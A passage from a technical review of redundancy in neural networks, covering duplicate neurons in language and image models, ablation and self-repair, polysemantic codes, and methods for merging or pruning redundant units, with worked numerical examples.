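Before the work on GPT-2, the figures for redundancy in language models were much higher. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied BERT and XLNet, two early models that researchers used mainly as a source of features for other tasks. They distinguished two kinds of redundancy:

- General redundancy is repeated information in the trained model, whatever task it later serves.
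- Task-specific redundancy covers everything that one particular task can do without, including information that isn't repeated anywhere but is irrelevant to the task.

Their "neurons" are the entries of the vectors that pass from layer to layer, not feed-forward units. Each of the 13 layers has 768, for a total of 9,984.

To measure general redundancy, they compared the activations of all these entries on about 44,000 words and grouped the entries whose activations were correlated. They then kept one randomly chosen entry from each group and trained classifiers on these for a range of language tasks. They could discard 85% of the entries in BERT and 92% in XLNet with no loss of average accuracy.

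Most of the discarded entries were not near-duplicates. The grouping used a distance of 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation, and the 85% and 92% figures come from a cut-off of 0.7. Two groups could therefore merge when the absolute correlation between their members averaged only about 0.3. The result is closer to the diffused redundancy of image classifiers, where many different subsets of units contain enough information for a simple task.

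With a stricter cut-off of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only entries from a single layer or neighbouring layers. Residual connections probably explain part of this, because they make an entry in one layer start out as a copy of the same entry in the layer below.

To measure task-specific redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the entries by their usefulness for each task and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy. In BERT, dividing sentences into phrases needed the most entries, 750, while recognising equivalent questions needed only 10. At least 92% of the entries were therefore redundant for each task. An entry that encodes the topic of a text might be unique in the model and still count as redundant for labelling nouns and verbs.

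### Larger and more recent models

GPT-2 small has a much larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, which led Gurnee and colleagues to wonder whether the share falls as models get larger. Size can't be the only factor, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share. But Dravid and colleagues did find this trend when they compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with up to about 30 billion parameters. The number of shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by 60%.

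The matching rule pairs each neuron with at most one partner, so this trend doesn't show how many duplicates each model contains. If one model has five neurons for a word and the other has one, there can be at most one pair, and at least four of the five are left out.

Evidence from OPT, an older family of open models, suggests that large models repeat simple word detectors less than one might expect. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter version that activate almost exactly when one of a few tokens appears, usually variants of the same word. Each layer had detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered more than 10,000, and most of the tokens detected in one layer had no detector in the layers below. Different layers therefore mostly detect different tokens. The analysis doesn't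 rule out duplicates within a layer.

Most current open-weight models use gated units, which have two incoming weight vectors instead of one. For an input x, the activation of such a unit is

Swish(g·x) · (w·x)

where g is the gate vector, w is the second incoming vector and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The unit then multiplies its outgoing vector by this activation. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of gated units in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen2.5, OLMo, Mistral and Yi families. They compared the three vectors within each unit, and found for example that g and w are usually almost perpendicular. They did not compare one unit with another.

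Other recent studies measure whole layers or the vectors that pass between them. *DOCS* (2025) reports that neighbouring layers of open language models have similar weights. In *DOTResize*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) merged similar entries of the vectors between layers. Cutting the width of Llama-3.1-8B by 20% this way raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.24 to 16.57. Deleting the weakest entries instead raised it to 29.33. Merging preserved more information than deletion, but the model clearly had too few duplicates that this method could merge to make up a fifth of its width.

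No published study appears to have counted near-duplicate feed-forward units inside a current open-weight model, either by their activations or by their weights. Dravid and colleagues compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in another, for models with up to about 2 million neurons each, so computation is not the main obstacle to such a count. It is also unknown whether the explanations that best fit GPT-2 also apply to gated units.

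Such a count would have to allow for sign reversals in gated units. Reversing the signs of both w and the outgoing vector reverses the sign of a unit's activation but leaves its contribution unchanged. Two units that do exactly the same job can therefore have a correlation of −1, and a search for high positive correlations would miss them. The search would also have to exclude dead units. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens.

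## What redundancy means for single-neuron and distributed codes

Researchers often try to explain a network by testing what each neuron responds to and what happens when they switch it off. Redundancy makes both results harder to interpret, because copies can hide a neuron's importance and several groups of neurons may each carry the same feature. How much this matters depends on how a layer encodes its features.

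### Local, distributed and redundant codes

Suppose a layer has three units, and p, q and r are the amounts of fur, grass and sky in an image. In a local code, each feature has its own unit. In a distributed code, many units together represent each feature, and no single unit is enough to recover it. In a redundant code, later layers can recover a feature from any of several separate sets of units. The table gives an example of each code for p = 2, q = 5 and r = 1.

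| Code | What the units compute | Activations | How to recover p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | p, q, r | 2, 5, 1 | read the first unit |
| Distributed | p + q, q + r, p + r | 7, 6, 3 | (7 − 6 + 3)/2 = 2 |
| Redundant | p, q, p + q | 2, 5, 7 | read the first unit, or subtract 5 from 7 |

If the first unit is deleted, the local code loses p but keeps q and r, while the distributed code no longer determines any of the three features exactly. The redundant code loses nothing, but it uses three units to represent only two features.

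A redundant code can also be local. If the units compute p, p and q, each unit still carries a single feature, and p has two copies.

### Which features recur in separately trained networks

If every network used a local code and learned the same features, each unit in one network would have a counterpart in any other. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues tested this with four networks based on AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. They trained all four on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and the networks' accuracies differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues then correlated the activations of each unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another.

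Many units had a near-perfect counterpart, especially in the first layer, but 17% of first-layer units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The unmatched share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and was 75% in the fifth. Mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

A unit that has no one-to-one match in another network may still partly match several units there. If one network has units for p and q, and another has units for p + q and p − q, the two networks share a subspace (all weighted sums of p and q) but divide it among their units differently.

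Li and colleagues looked for shared subspaces by predicting each unit's activation from a weighted sum of units in another network, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. An average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second gave a good trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. They concluded that these layers mix a local code with a slightly distributed one. In the other three layers, predictions were poor even with every unit available, so the evidence for shared subspaces there is weak.

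As with the near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2, matches between networks are weak evidence of duplication within a network. If two networks both compute p, q and r, their units match perfectly, but neither network contains duplicates. If one network computes p, p and q and another computes r, r and s, each contains a duplicate, but none of their units match.

Matching can still hint at duplication. Li and colleagues paired units in two ways, one that let several units share a partner and one that gave each unit a different partner. Some units had a good partner only when sharing was allowed, possibly because the networks use different numbers of units for the same subspace. For example, one network might have six filters for faces and the other five, though the six need not be copies of each other.

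### Switching off units in networks that generalise or memorise

Ablation measures what a unit contributes to the output, which its activations alone cannot show. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained some on correct labels and others on partly or wholly shuffled labels, which the networks had to memorise. They then set increasing numbers of randomly chosen units to zero and tracked accuracy on the training images.

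Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner under ablation than networks trained on the correct labels. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they were also more sensitive to random noise added to all the units, so the difference isn't specific to single units. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

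Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to hit units that affect its performance. Networks that memorise less don't necessarily contain more copies, since their extra units could be unimportant. Casper and colleagues found many linearly redundant units in networks trained on random labels, so memorising doesn't eliminate redundancy.

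Dropout may not make a network robust to more ablation than the dropout rate used in training, because a memorising network could learn just enough copies of each unit to withstand that rate. With three copies, the chance that all are off is 0.3³ = 2.7% when 30% of units are off, but 34% when 70% are off. Experiments on MNIST fitted this idea. Networks trained with dropout rates of 10% to 30% lost little accuracy when the share of units ablated was no higher than the training rate. Above that rate, the memorising networks lost accuracy much faster than the others. The researchers didn't check whether the networks contained such copies.

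They also asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are more important. Their selectivity index is

(μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_other is its mean activation on all the others. A unit with means of 9 and 1 scores 0.8. Selectivity hardly predicted the damage from ablation on MNIST, where the correlation was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers.

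Later work narrowed the conclusion that selective units matter little. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing all accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. According to the review *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they ablated several units together.

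*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised selectivity during training. Their networks did not need it, and in some cases learning it made them worse. These results don't affect the finding that memorising networks are more fragile, because that finding doesn't depend on selectivity.

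### Why removing one unit at a time misleads

Suppose two copies of a unit each add 3 to the score of the correct answer, and the only rival answer has a score of 2. The correct answer leads by 4. Removing one copy cuts the lead to 1, so the network still answers correctly, but removing both leaves the correct answer 2 behind, and the network gets it wrong. Anyone who removed the copies one at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither matters.

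A useful summary is the effect of removing several units together, divided by the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This ratio depends on how the units are arranged and on what the researcher measures. The loss in the table is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), a standard measure when there are two possible answers. In the last row, unit B adds 6 to the score only if it receives a signal from unit A.

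| Arrangement and measure | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, fall in the lead | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Two copies, rise in the loss | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.11 | 3.6 |
| A feeds B, fall in the lead | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |

A ratio above 1 means that ablating units one at a time underestimates their combined effect, as expected when one unit can stand in for another. A ratio below 1 means that the units' effects overlap, which can happen without any copies.

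Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, calculated this ratio for Geneformer, a Transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Kendiukhov ablated features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

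The ratio of the combined effect to the sum of the individual effects was 1.0 for one feature (by definition), 0.74 for two and 0.59 for three. If each of three features had an effect of 1 on its own, removing all three would have an effect of about 1.8. Kendiukhov interprets the falling ratio as redundancy that deepens with each added feature. The ratios do show that the effects overlap, but this is the opposite of the backup pattern, which would give a ratio above 1. Only 7 of 5,000 measured effects had such a ratio.

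The features in each triplet came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the early ones may have acted partly through the later ones, as A acts through B in the table. The ratio also wasn't specific to features with the same biological role. It averaged 0.59 for the seven triplets from a single biological pathway and was 0.56 for the one triplet that combined two pathways. These results are therefore weak evidence that Geneformer contains copies of its features.

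### Self-repair in language models

In language models, later layers sometimes make up for part of what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair. Self-repair differs from duplication within a layer because it requires later parts of the model to respond to the ablation. Two units in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so turning one off doesn't change the other's activation for the same input.

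In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so this compensation, known as self-repair, doesn't depend on dropout.

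The clearest example of a backup comes from GPT-2 small and involves its attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three heads normally help produce the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three only reduced the correct name's lead over the other name from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

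Gong and colleagues also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in every measurement of activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method detects backups for particular heads rather than general damage to the model.

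Some self-repair needs no backup heads. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the final normalisation step, which divides the model's internal vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, so this division amplifies everything that remains. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to a score of 15, removing it should leave 14.5. If the rest grows by 2%, the score is 14.79 instead, and the head appears to have contributed only 0.21, less than half its actual contribution.

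Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that supposed backups are often counterweights that were active all along. They studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons and measured the contribution E of later units, which closely followed a straight line:

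E = c + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. The constants c and γ differ between units. A counterweight has a negative γ. If c = 1 and γ = −3, for example, it contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. A conventional ablation would show only that the unit began to help after the main neuron failed, although its response to the signal never changed.

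Of 81 later units, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The proportion may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small on the two-name task, and the seven that followed the straight-line rule were all counterweights. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their backups already contributed something in the intact model and contributed more as more of the main heads were removed. The disagreement is mainly about whether to call such heads dormant.

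Compensation after an ablation is not enough to show that a model contains duplicates, meaning units that do the same job from the same input. The compensation could also come from a counterweight, a unit that responds to another unit's signal and opposes it.

### How redundancy and mixed units coexist

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. This seems hard to reconcile with redundancy, because if neurons are so scarce that features have to share them, the network should have none to spare for copies. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, resolve the conflict by treating a layer as a channel that has to carry information despite noise.

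Without noise, sharing units between features greatly reduces the number of units needed when features are rare. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, an ideal code needs only about 0.1 units per feature, so 100 units could represent about 1,000 features. Such a code has no redundancy, so losing any unit destroys information.

Dropout makes a code without redundancy fragile. If dropout erases a fraction D of the units in each of N layers, such a code keeps about (1 − D)^N of its capacity, while an error-correcting code keeps about 1 − D, however many layers there are. With 10% dropout and ten layers, the code without redundancy keeps about 35% of its capacity and the error-correcting code keeps about 90%.

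Mixed units can provide this error correction with fewer units than copying requires. The redundant code in the first table survives the loss of any one of its three units because the third unit responds to both features. Protecting p and q by copying would take four units: p, p, q and q. Redundancy can therefore favour polysemantic units. In image classifiers, a random subset of a layer's units can work almost as well as the whole layer, which is consistent with such a code.

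Marshall and Kirchner tested whether noise makes codes more redundant by training image networks with different dropout rates and measuring how much the activations varied in each direction. Higher dropout generally concentrated the variation in fewer directions. This suggests more redundancy, but it doesn't show what error-correcting code, if any, the network has learned.

### Why a few neurons can still control a behaviour

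A model with distributed and redundant codes might be expected to need thousands of neurons for even a simple task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found otherwise in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice and tested the top ones in two ways:

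- They kept only these neurons active and replaced the activation of every other feed-forward neuron with its average.
- They replaced the activations of the top neurons with their averages and left the others alone.

Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The neurons were removed together (a joint ablation), so the second result is also evidence against backups outside the group, which would have preserved the preference.

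The result doesn't rule out copies inside the circuit. If ten neurons did the same job and all ranked highly, the method would include all ten, so the circuit could be small compared with the model and still be larger than necessary. The method could instead give each copy a low rank, because it estimates the effect of changing one neuron at a time.

In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues identified four neurons whose automatically generated descriptions all mentioned capitals. Changing the activation of just one of them could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions tested. The other three evidently couldn't make up for the change, so neurons with similar descriptions aren't necessarily interchangeable.

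These findings are compatible with widespread redundancy. A layer can hold a feature in many places while later layers read it from only a few, and a small circuit for one behaviour is weak evidence of how many neurons the model needs for the others. But the findings are evidence against the idea that every important function has a full set of spare copies.

### How copies distort comparisons between layers

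Some researchers study whole layers instead of single neurons, partly to avoid these difficulties. A common method is to record a layer's activations for many inputs and measure how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, often to compare a network with a brain. Duplicate neurons can change the measured similarities without changing what the network computes.

Suppose unit A has activations (1, 1, 0) on three images and unit B has (0, 1, 1). We can measure the similarity of two images by multiplying each unit's two activations and adding the products. Images 1 and 2 then have a similarity of 1, as do images 2 and 3. If we replace A with four copies, each with a quarter of A's outgoing weight, the network's output is the same for every input. But the similarity of images 1 and 2 rises to 4 while that of images 2 and 3 stays at 1, so image 2 now seems much closer to image 1 than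 to image 3.

Theiss and colleagues worked out how much the similarity pattern in a network with one hidden layer can vary while the network computes the same function. Duplicating units changes how much existing features count towards the pattern, and groups of units whose contributions cancel can add features that have no effect on the output. For ReLU and similar activation functions, a wider layer allows a greater range of patterns, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If none of the inputs is redundant in a certain linear sense, the pattern can be made to correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen reference.

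Choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function can remove this freedom. Under conditions that Theiss and colleagues specify, all such solutions have the same similarity pattern at every sufficient width, and none contain cancelling groups. Copying a ReLU unit then leaves the similarities unchanged. A balanced unit that contributes 4 has an incoming vector of length 2, and its weight in the similarities is proportional to 2² = 4. Four balanced copies that contribute 1 each have incoming vectors of length 1, so their combined weight is the same. Weight decay favours small weights, so copies may distort comparisons less in networks trained with it, provided that training gets close enough to the minimum.

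## What redundant units cost to run and how they are merged

A feed-forward block with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 units and 1,000 outputs has 8 million weights, excluding biases, because each unit has 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights. If 400 of the units are surplus, they account for 800,000 weights and a tenth of the block's arithmetic.

| Cost | Whole block | 400 surplus units |
|---|---|---|
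| Storage, at two bytes per weight | 16 MB | 1.6 MB |
| Operations per input in use | 16 million | 1.6 million |
| Operations per example in training | about 48 million | about 4.8 million |
| Memory for training with Adam | 128 MB | 12.8 MB |

A trained network does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each input. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much as computing the output. The last row is for four-byte numbers, with a gradient and two running averages stored for every weight.

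Removing a tenth of the units in each of these blocks shrinks the model by less than a tenth, because the model also has weights elsewhere. If the blocks hold two thirds of the weights, the model shrinks by 6.7%. The weights between two neighbouring layers fall by a larger share if both layers shrink, because the number of these weights is the product of the two widths. Cutting both widths by 10% removes 19% of them.

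In convolutional networks, a filter with few weights can still require a lot of arithmetic. A 3×3 filter that reads 64 channels has 576 weights, but applying it at 32×32 positions takes about 590,000 multiplications.

Removing whole units makes the weight matrices smaller, so the network runs faster on ordinary hardware. Verma and colleagues note that setting scattered weights to zero often saves time only on special hardware.

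### Merging units that almost match

Parallel ReLU units merge exactly, but trained units are seldom exactly parallel. A typical procedure for imperfect copies is:

1. Group units whose incoming weight vectors point in nearly the same direction.
2. Choose a representative for each group, either one of its members or the average of their incoming vectors.
3. Multiply each member's outgoing weights by the length of its incoming vector, divided by the length of the representative's. The sum of the results becomes the representative's outgoing weights.
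4. Correct the next layer's biases, or the mean and variance of the activations.
5. Retrain the smaller network if it has lost too much accuracy.

Step 3 extends the exact rule for parallel ReLU units to a whole group. *Neuron Merging* (2020) puts the multipliers for a whole layer in a scaling matrix and multiplies it into the next layer's weights, so the matrix adds no computation when the network runs.

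Methods differ mainly in how they group the units. In *Efficient and Flexible Method for Reducing Moderate-size Deep Neural Networks with Condensation*, Chen and Xu (2024) set a threshold for cosine similarity and keep the unit with the most neighbours above that threshold. In *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025) use k-means clustering to look for the grouping that minimises the total squared distance between units and their group's average. They call their method model folding.

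Folding groups units by their incoming and outgoing weights together. This is stricter than necessary, since merging only requires similar incoming weights and the outgoing weights can be added whatever their values. But it tends to keep apart units with nearly equal incoming weights and large, opposite outgoing weights, like the pair with 50.5 and −49.5, which together compute something no single unit can.

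Grouping units by their weights misses those that behave alike but have different weights. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares activations on a sample of inputs. Two units can merge if their activations have a high cosine similarity after subtracting the means, and if few inputs activate one unit but not the other. Sigmoid units need a different method because they lack ReLU's scaling property. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) proposes one that involves no retraining.

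The correction in step 4 can be a small regression, which *CORP* (2026) uses after deleting units. Suppose a deleted unit's activation averages 2, a kept unit's averages 3, and the deleted unit's rises by 0.5 on average when the kept unit's rises by 1. The best straight-line prediction of the deleted activation is then half the kept one plus 0.5. If the deleted unit had an outgoing weight of 4, the kept unit's outgoing weight and the next layer's bias each rise by 2.

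Many image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which adjusts each unit's weighted sums to a set mean and variance. Averaging imperfectly correlated units reduces the variance, and the signal fades over many layers. With four units of variance 1 and an average correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7. Wang and colleagues would multiply this average by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2, to restore the variance. When they have no data, they estimate the correlations from the weights, or generate a batch of synthetic images from the statistics stored in the network.

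### How large the error can be

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a simple bound for merging two units. Suppose unit j merges into unit i, which keeps its incoming weights and gains j's outgoing weight. The output then changes in size by

|aⱼ| · |σ(wⱼ·x) − σ(wᵢ·x)| ≤ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ ‖x‖

The inequality holds for any activation function whose slope is between 0 and 1, which includes ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

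Take wᵢ = (1, 0.5), wⱼ = (1.03, 0.54) and aⱼ = 2. The incoming vectors differ by (0.03, 0.04), which has length 0.05, so for an input of length 5 the error is at most 2 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.5. The input (3, 4) reaches this limit, because the weighted sums are 5 and 5.25. For (4, −3), both sums are 2.5, so the error is zero. Deleting unit j without adjusting anything would change the output by 10.5 on the first input and by 5 on the second.

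Replacing both units with their average can be more accurate than keeping either one. If both outgoing weights are 2, a unit with the averaged incoming weights (1.015, 0.52) and outgoing weight 4 gives 20.5 on the input (3, 4), exactly what the pair gives. With ReLU, errors arise only on inputs that activate one unit but not the other, which is a good reason to compare the units' on/off patterns before merging them. If the outgoing weights differ but have the same sign, the average must weight each unit's incoming vector by its outgoing weight.

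Errors from many merges add up. If each of 400 merges causes an error of up to 0.5, the total could reach 200. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical total is only 20 times the typical single error.

Srinivas and Babu repeatedly merged the pair with the smallest value of aⱼ²‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖², averaged over the next layer's units and with adjustments for vector length and bias. A pair can score low because the units are alike or because one of them has tiny outgoing weights. They tested the method on a digit classifier with 500 units in its largest layer and an accuracy of 99.06%, without retraining:

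| Units removed | Merging | Deleting units with small weights | Deleting random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 97.81% |
| 440 | 97.99% | 94.32% | 89.25% |
| 470 | 94.18% | 62.06% | 69.82% |

Removing 440 units eliminated 87% of the network's weights. In a version of AlexNet, the method removed 35% of the weights, and accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. In a smaller test on spam detection, the method failed completely without the step that adds the outgoing weights.

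### When deletion loses less

Merging isn't always better than deletion at the same final size. Suppose a layer with three units has to shrink to two. The table gives the squared change in the layer's incoming weights under each method. Deletion replaces the shortest weight vector with zero, and merging replaces both vectors in the closest pair with their average.

| Incoming vectors | Deleting the shortest | Merging the closest pair |
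|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 4.21 |
| (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 3.2) | 9 | 0.02 |

Deletion suits a surplus unit that is small and unlike the others, and merging suits one that is large and has a near-copy.

Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Less, Fold More*, proved that merging keeps a layer's weights at least as close to the originals as deletion does, if the merged layer may keep one extra unit. That unit can be the average of all the units that deletion would remove, and the average is at least as close to them, in total squared distance, as zero is. One extra unit hardly matters in a layer that keeps 128. But the theorem is only about changes in the weights, and a smaller change in the weights can still do more harm to the output.

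Saukh and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal size in more than 1,000 trained models. In image classifiers, merging usually preserved more accuracy than deleting units with small weights, especially at moderate to high compression. This was usually still true after one to five epochs of retraining. A training penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero, narrowed the gap at low compression. With very high learning rates in Adam, deletion could preserve more accuracy than merging.

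They also trained 18 language models with 60 million parameters and shrank only the feed-forward layers. Merging gave a lower perplexity than deletion in 16 of the 18 models at a 20% reduction in units, and in 15 at a 50% reduction. The exceptions were all trained at the lowest of the three learning rates.

Even where merging worked best, it did considerable damage. In the model with the lowest original perplexity, 29.3, merging 20% of the units raised perplexity to 44.3, and merging half raised it to 289. If a fifth of the units had been close copies, the first merger should have barely raised perplexity. The result fits the finding that GPT-2's near-duplicate neurons rarely have similar weights, since a method that groups units by weights would miss such neurons.

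Merging has an advantage over deletion partly because it keeps the removed units' contributions, but deletion can keep them too if the remaining units' outgoing weights are adjusted. *GRAIL* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the original network on a small set of unlabelled examples, finds the weighted sums of the remaining activations that best predict all the original ones, and builds these sums into the next layer's weights. In the earlier example where unit C equals A plus B, this procedure would delete C and add its outgoing weight to those of both A and B, although C is a copy of neither.

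The adjustment improved both merged and pruned networks in 576 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. In 72 CLIP models tested on ImageNet, it helped the pruned models more than the merged ones, and the pruned models were more accurate after it. Merging is therefore most useful when there is no data for the adjustment.

### Shrinking condensed networks

Chen and Xu tested merging on a network that predicts chemical changes in burning methane. Its hidden layers had 3,200, 1,600, 800 and 400 units. They merged units in three stages and trained for 5,000 steps after each.

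| Stage | First two hidden layers | Cosine threshold | Weights | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,200 and 1,600 | none | 6.80 million | 0.0228 |
| First merger | 2,205 and 1,600 | 0.9 | 5.19 million | 0.0169 |
| Second merger | 1,105 and 1,600 | 0.8 | 3.40 million | 0.0145 |
| Third merger | 1,105 and 1,309 | 0.999 | 2.85 million | 0.0143 |

The final network had 42% of the original weights and gave almost identical results in a simulation of a turbulent flame. The loss fell at every stage, but the extra training may explain that. The network started from unusually small weights (s = 1 in the notation used for early alignment), so its training was not typical. A threshold of 0.8 allows angles of up to 37°, so many of the merged units were only roughly parallel.

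Merging the first layer made the second layer's units much more alike, even before retraining. After two mergers, a threshold even slightly below 0.999 could have left fewer than ten units in the second layer. Chen and Xu do not establish the cause, but merging copies can have this effect. Suppose the first layer has two copies, and each of two second-layer units receives input from a different one. Their incoming vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. Once the copies merge, both units receive the same input with weight 1, and their cosine similarity becomes 1. The second-layer units were already duplicates before the merge, but comparing their weights could not detect it.

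In a second test, Chen and Xu shrank MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One round of merging halved its weights, and accuracy after retraining was 88.0%, compared with 88.2% originally. Further rounds left 11.5% of the weights and reduced accuracy to 83.2%. The reduction of nearly 90% doesn't measure how much of the network consisted of copies, because the method also merged spatial filters that read different channels, which do different jobs even if their weights match, and relied on retraining to repair the damage. For the last layer, it used a cosine threshold of only 0.4, which allows angles of up to 66°.

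### Folding larger networks

Wang and colleagues tested folding without retraining. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still exceeded 80% accuracy after losing 70% of its weights, while networks pruned by weight size were barely better than chance. If every layer shrinks by the same factor, removing 70% of the weights means removing about 45% of the units, because most weights connect two layers that both shrink. Wider versions of the networks they tested lost less accuracy, which is consistent with redundancy growing with width in other image classifiers.

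Results were weaker on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023. The table compares methods at a 20% reduction, with accuracy averaged over four question-answering and reasoning tests. FLAP uses sample text to choose which units to delete, then corrects the biases.

| Method | Needs data | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.68 | 65.6% |
| Deletion by weight size | no | 36,136 | 35.4% |
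| Folding | no | 13.33 | 50.2% |
| Folding, then retraining the normalisation layers | yes | 8.95 | 55.3% |
| FLAP | yes | 6.87 | 61.8% |

Folding clearly beat deletion by weight size, which reduced the model's accuracy to chance. It scored almost 12 percentage points below FLAP, which uses data, though Wang and colleagues describe folding as only very slightly worse than such methods. They left the first 11 of the model's 32 blocks and the last two untouched, and removed 40% to 50% from the feed-forward layers in between, so the result is weak evidence of how many copies a typical layer contains.

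Verma and colleagues avoid fixed groups. Their merging method, which they applied to the vectors passed between layers in Llama-3.1-8B, can divide each removed entry's signal among several remaining entries. This works better for information spread over many units than for exact copies.

### Removable units that are not copies

Some units can be removed without changing the network's output, even though no other unit in the layer resembles them. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) use the fact that a ReLU unit that is active on every permitted input behaves as a linear function. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two units compute ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(3 − x). The first rises with x while the second falls, and their incoming (weight, bias) vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, 3), are 63° apart. But both units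 are always active, so the second equals 4 minus the first. The second can therefore be removed by subtracting its outgoing weight from the first unit's and adding four times that weight to the next layer's bias.

Accuracy can also hide real losses. Srinivas and Babu's digit classifier was still 97.8% accurate after 300 of its 500 units were deleted at random, with no compensation. A classifier's answer changes only when another class scores higher than the leading one, so its outputs can shift considerably before accuracy falls. Retraining also hides losses, because the remaining units learn to do work they did not do before. A compression rate therefore shows how small a network can become and still pass a particular test. The share of units that are copies can be much lower.

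### Why merging does not recover the cost of training

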